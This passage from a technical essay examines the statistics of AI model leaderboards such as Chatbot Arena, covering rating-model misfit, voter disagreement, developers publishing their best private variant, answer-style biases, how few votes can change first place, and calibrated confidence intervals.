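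The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the total. Some of this is noise, because a finite sample of votes will have a cyclic part even if the votes follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Xing simulated 2,000 such datasets, and their cyclic part averaged 2.5 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, a cyclic part at least as large as the real one had a probability of 0.008. The excess remained when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, and it was largest for coding prompts.

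After a correction for noise, the best possible scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For evenly matched models, this means a typical error of about 2 percentage points in a predicted win rate, or 15 Arena points. That is small across a whole leaderboard but about twice the 7-point gap between the top two models in late November 2026. Each model's errors roughly cancel over its past opponents, because the fit reproduces its total wins. The errors matter when someone uses the scores to predict a particular match-up, or when the mix of opponents changes.

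In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) tested both the Gaussian model and Bradley-Terry on Chatbot Arena votes. They fitted strengths to half of the votes and measured how far the predicted win rates were from the results in the other half. They compared this distance with a threshold it would exceed 5 percent of the time if the model were correct. They repeated the test on many random splits, first with the five AI models that appeared most often, then with larger sets of up to 21.

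About 10 percent of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups, compared with about 60 percent for 21 AI models. Makur and Singh conclude that either statistical model describes a group of about nine well, and suggest groups of that size for a rating system with several tiers. Their test treats "A on the left, B on the right" as a different match-up from the reverse, so any advantage for one position also counts as evidence against the statistical models. Some of the misfit they found may come from the page layout rather than from cycles.

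Cycles also appear when a language model does the judging. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them both on individual prompts and in overall results between models, and identified the judge's preference for one answer position as a major cause. Many automatic benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline, but when there are cycles, the ranking can depend on which baseline is used. With the 2-4-9 die as the baseline, 3-5-7 comes first and 1-6-8 last, but with 1-6-8 as the baseline, 2-4-9 comes first and 3-5-7 last. The paper found that comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry to the results gave rankings closer to human ones, so the fit can still be useful when the data contain cycles.

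### Voters who want different things

A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives the standard example, the Condorcet paradox. If three people rank three models as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, whose inconsistent choices may come from a mixture of consistent orderings. Xing notes that the cycles in the Arena votes could also have this cause, since the votes combine many people and prompts.

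Disagreement between voters can matter without producing a cycle. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe two electorates that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60 percent of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40 percent in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In this electorate, 50 percent of users rank a first, 30 percent rank b first and 20 percent rank c first, and everyone ranks f fourth.

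In both electorates, the model with the earlier letter wins exactly 60 percent of the votes in every pair. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives both electorates the same scores, ranking the models alphabetically with each about 24 points above the next. If each person votes once, the standard errors are also the same, and so is any lower-bound ranking.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. Every user in the second electorate finds their favourite, but the 40 percent minority in the first finds only its fourth, fifth and sixth choices. Replacing c with f would give that minority its favourite, and the majority would still have a and b.

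The two electorates differ in how one person's votes relate to each other. In the first, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers e to f, while in the second, most people prefer b to a, f to e, or both. A site could detect the difference by collecting several votes from each person, but a fit that treats every vote separately loses this information.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a leaderboard should be "locally stable". A list of the top k models is locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on it. The first electorate's top three fails because 40 percent of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is above the limit of one third. The second electorate's top three passes easily.

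The method asks each user to make several comparisons and builds the list in rounds, each time choosing models for the users whom earlier choices served badly. Its proven guarantee is weak, because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16/k for a single list of k models and up to four times that for a full ranking. For a top ten, that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The case for using the method in practice depends on simulations, in which it did much better than its guarantee.

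One simulation used the top 20 models in a set of about 140,000 LMArena votes. The researchers treated the 20 largest prompt categories as groups of users and gave each user a random variation on their category's Bradley-Terry ranking. With little variation within groups, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test for its top four and top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it didn't fail at all. The new rankings passed every time. Real users ask about several kinds of things, so treating categories as separate groups may exaggerate how divided users are.

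*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* also found substantial disagreement between groups of LMArena voters over which of two models is better. A maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory, picks a model at random, with the chances set so that no other model would beat the pick more than half the time. It would give each of the three dice a one-third chance. This could suit a service that sends prompts to several models, but it doesn't produce a ranking.

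### Differences that voters fail to notice

Voters with the same taste can still produce misleading results if some differences between answers are harder to see than others. Xing models this by multiplying the real difference between two answers by the attention that voters give it:

log-odds of a vote = default preference + attention × difference in quality.

When voters pay little attention, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw most voters missed. A site can't tell which from the votes alone. If voters' attention halves, the site also needs about four times as many votes to find out which answer is better.

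Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best model, B is second and C is third. A's advantages are subtle, so it wins only 60 percent of votes against each of the others, while C's faults are obvious next to B's answers, so B wins 88 percent of votes against C. Most voters pick the better model in every pair, but if all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 21 points ahead of A. As with related models, B's large win over C makes up for its loss to A. Xing's finding of cycles is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't establish it, since disagreement among voters would also produce cycles.

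### Rankings for a person, a language or a task

If voters and prompts differ, a site could publish separate rankings, but each would have fewer votes, so differences between the rankings would be partly noise.

The problem is worst for individuals. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed personal rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted in at least 25 battles. The average agreement between a personal ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most people's preferences.

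These figures are weak evidence of differences in taste. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, spread over 20 models, so a typical model had about six votes from each person. By the earlier rule of thumb, a score based on six votes would have an interval of about 280 points either way. If the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 70 points, as on the Arena board of mid-November 2026, scores this noisy would have a correlation of only about 0.44 with the true strengths, even if everyone had the same taste. The older models in this dataset probably differed more in strength, which would raise the correlation.

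Both averages come from the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the rating methods. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that Bradley-Terry gives extreme scores to models that have only a few votes and have won or lost all of them, while Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it gradually. The significance tests compare the averages with zero, but the useful comparison is with the agreement that would appear if all users shared one ranking.

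*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to Arena votes from different language families. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4 fell to 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings from small language families are less reliable because they have few votes, which probably explains some of the movement. But grouping votes by language made them much easier to predict, so the differences aren't only noise.

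Age affects how often people call a tie, as well as which model they prefer. In the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues found that participants aged 55 and over called a tie in 12.5 percent of comparisons, against 9.7 percent for those aged 18 to 34. A draw margin that suits one age group is therefore slightly wrong for another.

The prompt-dependent rankings by Avelar Menendez and colleagues come with intervals, which help separate real differences from noise. For prompts tagged only as specific (asking for something precise), Grok-4 ranked first, and its interval included no other rank. For prompts tagged only as problem-solving, it ranked ninth, with a range of 6 to 10. These ranges do not overlap, so a single rank for Grok-4 would mislead at least one group of users, although single-tag results are partly extrapolations. ChatGPT-4o was more consistent, ranking between first and fourth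 on all ten tags, and Amazon's Nova Pro never ranked above seventh. An overall ranking can therefore describe some models well and others badly.

### Which failures Bradley-Terry shares

Switching from TrueSkill to a Bradley-Terry fit, or back again, avoids almost none of these problems.

| Assumption in Case V | Does Bradley-Terry share it? | What could reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One number per model | Yes | Leads that do not cancel around a loop of models |
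| Bell-shaped variation | No, but it assumes another fixed shape | Graded answers |
| Equal spread | Yes | Win rates close to even against strong and weak opponents alike |
| Uncorrelated answers | Yes, though equal correlations do no harm | Lopsided results or frequent ties between related models |
| One population of judges | Yes | Several votes from each person |

The difference in shape hardly matters for closely matched models. Arena's sandwich intervals are more robust to misspecification than TrueSkill's σ, but both narrow around the scores the method converges to, even if those scores put Y below Z or B above A.

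### What happens to sigma

More votes reduce the sampling error but not the error from a wrong statistical model. Xing's results imply a typical error of about 15 points in predicting a single match-up. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is also about 15 points when each has about 1,100 votes, which is close to the minimum for Arena to list a model. With more votes than that, σ keeps shrinking, but the extra votes help less and less in determining which of two particular models people prefer.

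A site could widen every σ to allow for this. Splitting the 15-point error equally between the two models adds about 10 points of uncertainty to each. This combines with the sampling error as the square root of the sum of squares. On the early September board, the standard error of Claude Fable 5.1 would rise from 5.6 points to 11.8, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 1.5 to 10.5. The gap between their standard errors would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.3. Fable 5.1 led by 6 points, so it would then stay ahead of Opus 4.6 at both the 95 percent limit and three sigma. The 10-point figure is a rough guide, because it comes from older votes and treats the misfit as independent for each model. But adding the same allowance to every model makes their uncertainties more alike, so a lower-bound score would change the order less often.

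## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. It does not account for a developer that saw several scores and published only the best, or for voters who favour long answers regardless of content. A lower-bound score does not account for these errors either. It can happen to offset part of one if that error is largest for models with few votes, but it can also make one worse.

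### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these tests. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on Arena's board for questions about images. Arena publishes results only for models that become publicly available, so a developer could release the best variant and keep the other scores private. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

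A developer can gain from picking the highest-scoring of several variants even if they are all equally good. Suppose 50 such variants each get about 3,000 votes and an interval of ±11 points, so the standard error is 5.6 points. On average, the largest of 50 random errors is 2.25 standard errors above zero, so the best score will be about 12.6 points too high. With 27 variants, it will be about 11 points too high.

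Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to this estimate. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case. They assume a slightly larger standard error and multiply it by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80. That multiplier overstates the average highest error among 50 variants by about a quarter.

The larger disagreement is about variants that differ in strength. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena had objected to an earlier claim of about 100. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assume, and that the simulation mixes gains from luck with gains from real differences in strength.

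That objection is largely right. Suppose the true strengths of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The best score will be about 47 points above the average variant's strength, with about 43 of those points coming from real differences in strength and only about 4 from luck. Luck adds less here than when the variants are identical, because a variant that is actually better usually wins.

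A buyer benefits from those 43 points if the company sells the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues warned that nothing guaranteed this. Under Arena's current policy, a developer that wants its score published at an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Even if the two are identical, the 43 points show only that Arena's voters prefer the variant, possibly for its style.

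Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped. The difference, 17 ± 30 points, is consistent with chance, but a developer exploits chance by publishing the higher score. With intervals this wide, the better of two identical models' scores is about 6 points higher, on average, than the score from a single submission.

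### What the penalty does to an inflated score

The next table shows how many points too high a newcomer at ±11 would rank relative to another model.

| Comparison | By score | By 95% lower limit | By three-sigma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 equal variants, against a rival at ±11 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Best of 50 equal variants, against a rival at ±5 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Single honest entry, against a rival at ±5 | 0 | −6.0 | −9.2 |

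When two models are equally new, their penalties cancel and the whole error remains. The lower-bound score removes half to three quarters of the error when a new model is compared with an established one, but it also deducts the same number of points from a new model whose developer tested only that model and published the result. Removing the full 12.6 points would require a multiplier of about 4.1, and the honest developer's model would then score 12.6 points too low against the established one.

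Selection also makes the lower limit less reliable. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 equally strong variants raises the chance that its true strength is below the lower limit of its 95 percent interval from 2.5 percent to 72 percent. If the lower limit is set three standard errors below the score, the chance rises from 0.13 percent to about 6.5 percent.

A site that knows how many variants a developer tested could correct for this. A multiplier of 3.29 for the best of 50 would bring the chance back to 2.5 percent, while a single entry could keep 1.96. Readers could check the correction only if the site published the number of tests, as Singh and colleagues recommend. They also propose banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. A limit of three equal variants would reduce the expected error from 12.6 points to 4.7.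 Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants and withdraw an unreleased model before its score is final.

### Counting only votes cast after release

Arena argues that the error disappears as new votes arrive, because the luck that made one variant score highest doesn't carry over to them. In 2025, it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current "preliminary" tag applies regardless of how many models the developer tested.

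The error shrinks gradually if the site still counts the old votes, and disappears at once if it counts only the new ones. If a model keeps its 3,000 votes from before release and adds 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the error remains, or 7.6 of the 12.6 points. At 27,000 total votes, 1.4 points remain.

Discarding old votes widens the interval. After 2,000 new votes, it would be about ±13.5, compared with ±8.5 if the site used all 5,000. For the best of 50 equal variants, discarding the old votes still reduces the typical error, from about 8 points to 7. An honest entry's score becomes less precise, but using only new votes doesn't raise or lower it on average, whereas a lower-bound ranking would always lower it.

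On 12 July 2026, Arena updated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards to count only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its Leaderboard Changelog. Doing this for every model tested before release would remove the part of the score that came from luck, without penalizing other models. It would not remove any advantage a developer gained by choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, because new voters probably have similar tastes.

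### Models that appear more often

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data, OpenAI's 20.4 percent, and a group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 29.7 percent combined. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9 percent, and that an earlier figure of 8.8 percent had left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The revised paper lists 41 fully open-source models separately, with 8.9 percent. The two open groups together have 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

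Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree about whether battles are distributed fairly among models. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues point to the highest share of a day's battles that any one model from a company reached, which was 34 percent for both Google and OpenAI and 3.3 percent for the small company Reka. These figures come from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, and a company with more models has more chances of a high maximum. Neither point could explain a tenfold difference, but a launch might explain part of it, since OpenAI's 34 percent was for GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in the model's name.

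Uneven exposure would also affect the ranking directly on a lower-bound board, because extra votes shrink a model's penalty. Going from about 3,000 votes to 27,000 narrows the interval from ±11 to ±5. With no change in the model, that raises its 95 percent lower limit by 6 points and its three-sigma score by 9. On the early September 2026 text board, 6 points separated third place from sixth.

Suppose two equally strong models join on the same day, and one appears ten times as often. When the interval for the model shown more often has narrowed to ±5 points, the other's is still about ±16, so ranking by the 95 percent lower limit puts the second model about 11 points behind. How often the site shows each model would therefore affect the ranking. Singh and colleagues report that Arena gave extra battles to models in the top ten, which could help those models stay there on a lower-bound board.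 Arena also gave extra battles to new models, which would work against this effect. Its current policy makes a public model's chance of appearing "typically uniform", but allows adjustments.

Exposure also gives developers training data, because a company that serves its own model receives the prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training data from arena battles. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent. On a general-knowledge test, all three scored between 64 and 67 percent. The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent equals about 200 Arena points, far more than any penalty discussed here. But an AI model judged the answers, and Arena objects that the result therefore doesn't show what human voters would prefer. If such training does win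 over human voters, a lower-bound score would count their votes like any others.

A model's confidence interval doesn't account for changes in the prompts after the model stops getting battles. In spring 2025, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had an average of ten or fewer battles over about seven weeks, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. (Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models.) The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A retired model's interval shows only how precisely the site measured it on the old mix of prompts, and the model might do better or worse today.

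### Biases that more votes do not remove

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) addressed why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, which users kept asking. Adjusting for the length and formatting of answers changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emotional tone and emoji to the adjustment, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped while Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for answer length was about eight times the one for Markdown headings.

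If voters' bias toward long answers gives a model 52 percent of votes against opponents it would otherwise tie with, its score rises by 14 points. With a 95 percent confidence interval of ±11 points, the model's lower limit is 3 points above the score it would have without the bias. At ±5 the lower limit is 9 points above that score, and with unlimited votes it would be 14 points above. A lower-bound score therefore leaves out part of the bias while a model is new and includes more of it as votes accumulate.

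Some biases affect every model alike. If voters favour the answer on the left and the site assigns sides at random, each model benefits in about half its battles. Suppose the left side adds 70 points, enough to win 60 percent of votes between equal models. A model 100 points stronger than its opponent would then win 63.5 percent of votes instead of 64.0, and its apparent lead would shrink to 96 points. The bias compresses the scale slightly but hardly affects the order.

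Arena inserts some battles into ordinary chats, where a model has an advantage if the user was chatting with a model from the same company. This advantage, which Arena began correcting for in May 2026, can change the ranking. If it were worth 20 points and a fifth of a model's votes came from chats with its own company's models, the model's uncorrected score would be about 4 points too high. Companies with popular chat models would benefit most.

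Counting the votes from these battles also narrows the confidence intervals. On a lower-bound board without the correction, both the bias and the narrower intervals would have raised the scores of a favoured company's models.

Correcting a bias requires knowing which part of a preference to remove. Someone who chose to chat with one company's model may like how that company's models write, and the correction removes this taste along with any unfair advantage. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search board for style by default because style affected votes differently there than on other boards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how the company's rival arena adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. An arena that left out loading time could mistake a fast model for a better one, and more votes would not correct the error.

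### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage, deleted the votes that contributed most, and refit the scores to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. Both deleted votes were losses by the version that moved up, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

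Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top model in each study.

| Dataset | Votes | Deleted, Huang and colleagues | Deleted, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
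| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

These numbers may be higher than the true minimums, because both methods choose votes by approximation. The gap between the two results for WebDev Arena suggests they are, though differences in how the studies handle ties may explain some of it.

The percentage of votes that must be removed to erase a lead can sound more alarming than it is. If two models have met 10,000 times, a lead is statistically significant at the 95 percent level once one has won about 196 more votes than the other. Deleting 196 of the leader's wins, less than 2 percent of the votes, produces a tie, as does reversing 98. After a million votes, deleting 0.2 percent would erase a lead that is just significant. Even a well-supported lead can depend on a small share of a large dataset if someone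 can choose which votes to remove.

Removing two votes could change the order of the top models only because they were practically tied. An average model in that dataset had about 1,800 votes and a standard error of about 8 points, and removing two surprising losses would raise its score by less than one point. The confidence intervals already showed that the order of two models this close was uncertain. The MT-Bench ranking was harder to change, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also had only six models, and the gaps between models are usually larger when there are fewer of them.

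Using a lower-bound score doesn't make close rankings harder to overturn, because one model still has to come first. On the September text board, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 High by 2 points in score, but by only 0.4 points in the three-sigma score. By a rough calculation that ignores Arena's weighting, deleting about 160 of Fable 5's wins would have erased the 2-point lead, and deleting about 30 would have erased the 0.4-point lead.

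Requiring a clear difference helps more. Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked a pair of neighbouring models in each dataset and counted the changes needed to reverse their order. Reversing the order and also separating the two intervals took 13 times as many changes on average. If a site ranked one model above another only when their intervals didn't overlap, its ranking would be harder to change. However, Huang and colleagues found cases where deleting a few votes made a model lose its sole first place even under such a rule.

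Random mistakes do much less damage than votes chosen by an attacker. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena data, the overall ranking stayed nearly the same. In their simulations, an attacker using this method needed about 74 votes on average to move a chosen model into or out of a top group, compared with 92 for an earlier method. A lower-bound score might help such an attacker, because extra votes for a model would narrow its interval as well as raise its score.

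In one test, removing the most influential model and all its battles from the Chatbot Arena data changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. Some of this movement comes from losing 6 percent of the votes. When Arena retires a model, it avoids the problem by keeping the model's old battles in the calculation.

### Intervals based on past errors

A site could try to measure its systematic errors and widen the intervals to match. Kargi and Salinas do this in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) for leaderboards on which AI models are the judges. They cite a case from Arena-Hard in which Gemini 2.5 won 79 percent of comparisons under one judge and 49 percent under another. The published intervals were about ±2 points, because they measured only how much the result would vary with the same judge.

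Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges score answers from 55 models and compared the resulting ratings with ratings from human votes. Each model appeared about 900 times per judge. The judges mostly got the order right but rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. Resampling the comparisons can't reveal this error, because it appears in every sample.

Their remedy is called conformal prediction. They take 27 models that have both kinds of rating, divide each model's error by its standard error, and sort the results. The 26th smallest becomes the multiplier q, and a new model's interval is

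rating from the AI judge ± q × standard error.

If new models resemble the old ones, at least 90 percent of such intervals will contain the rating that human voters would give. The method doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

The resulting intervals were typically 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. By the earlier rule of thumb, sampling error alone would give a 90 percent interval about 38 points wide. Kargi and Salinas then replaced each win or loss with a probability based on the size of the judge's score difference, so that narrow wins no longer counted as much as decisive ones. This reduced the average error from 46 points to 18 and narrowed the intervals to between 74 and 143 points.

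The 90 percent coverage is an average over all models, so the intervals could still fail more often for one company's models or for a new kind of model. Training a model specifically to score well with the judge would also violate the assumption that new models resemble old ones.

An arena has no better rating to check its human votes against, but it could compare early scores with later ones. For the six web-development models compared earlier, the largest change from the early September score to the latest one was 2.9 times the early standard error. An 80 percent conformal interval from six models uses the largest ratio, so its multiplier would be 2.9, compared with 1.28 for a bell curve. A 90 percent interval needs at least nine models. The 80 percent interval would allow for lucky early scores and changes in the mix of opponents. It would not account for a bias towards long answers, because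 that would affect the early and later scores equally.

Multiplying the standard error also works less well on an arena than in the study, where every model had a similar number of comparisons. A model with 76,000 votes would get almost no allowance for bias, even though its votes could be as biased as a new model's. A fixed allowance in points, like the 10-point one for misfit, would suit bias better.
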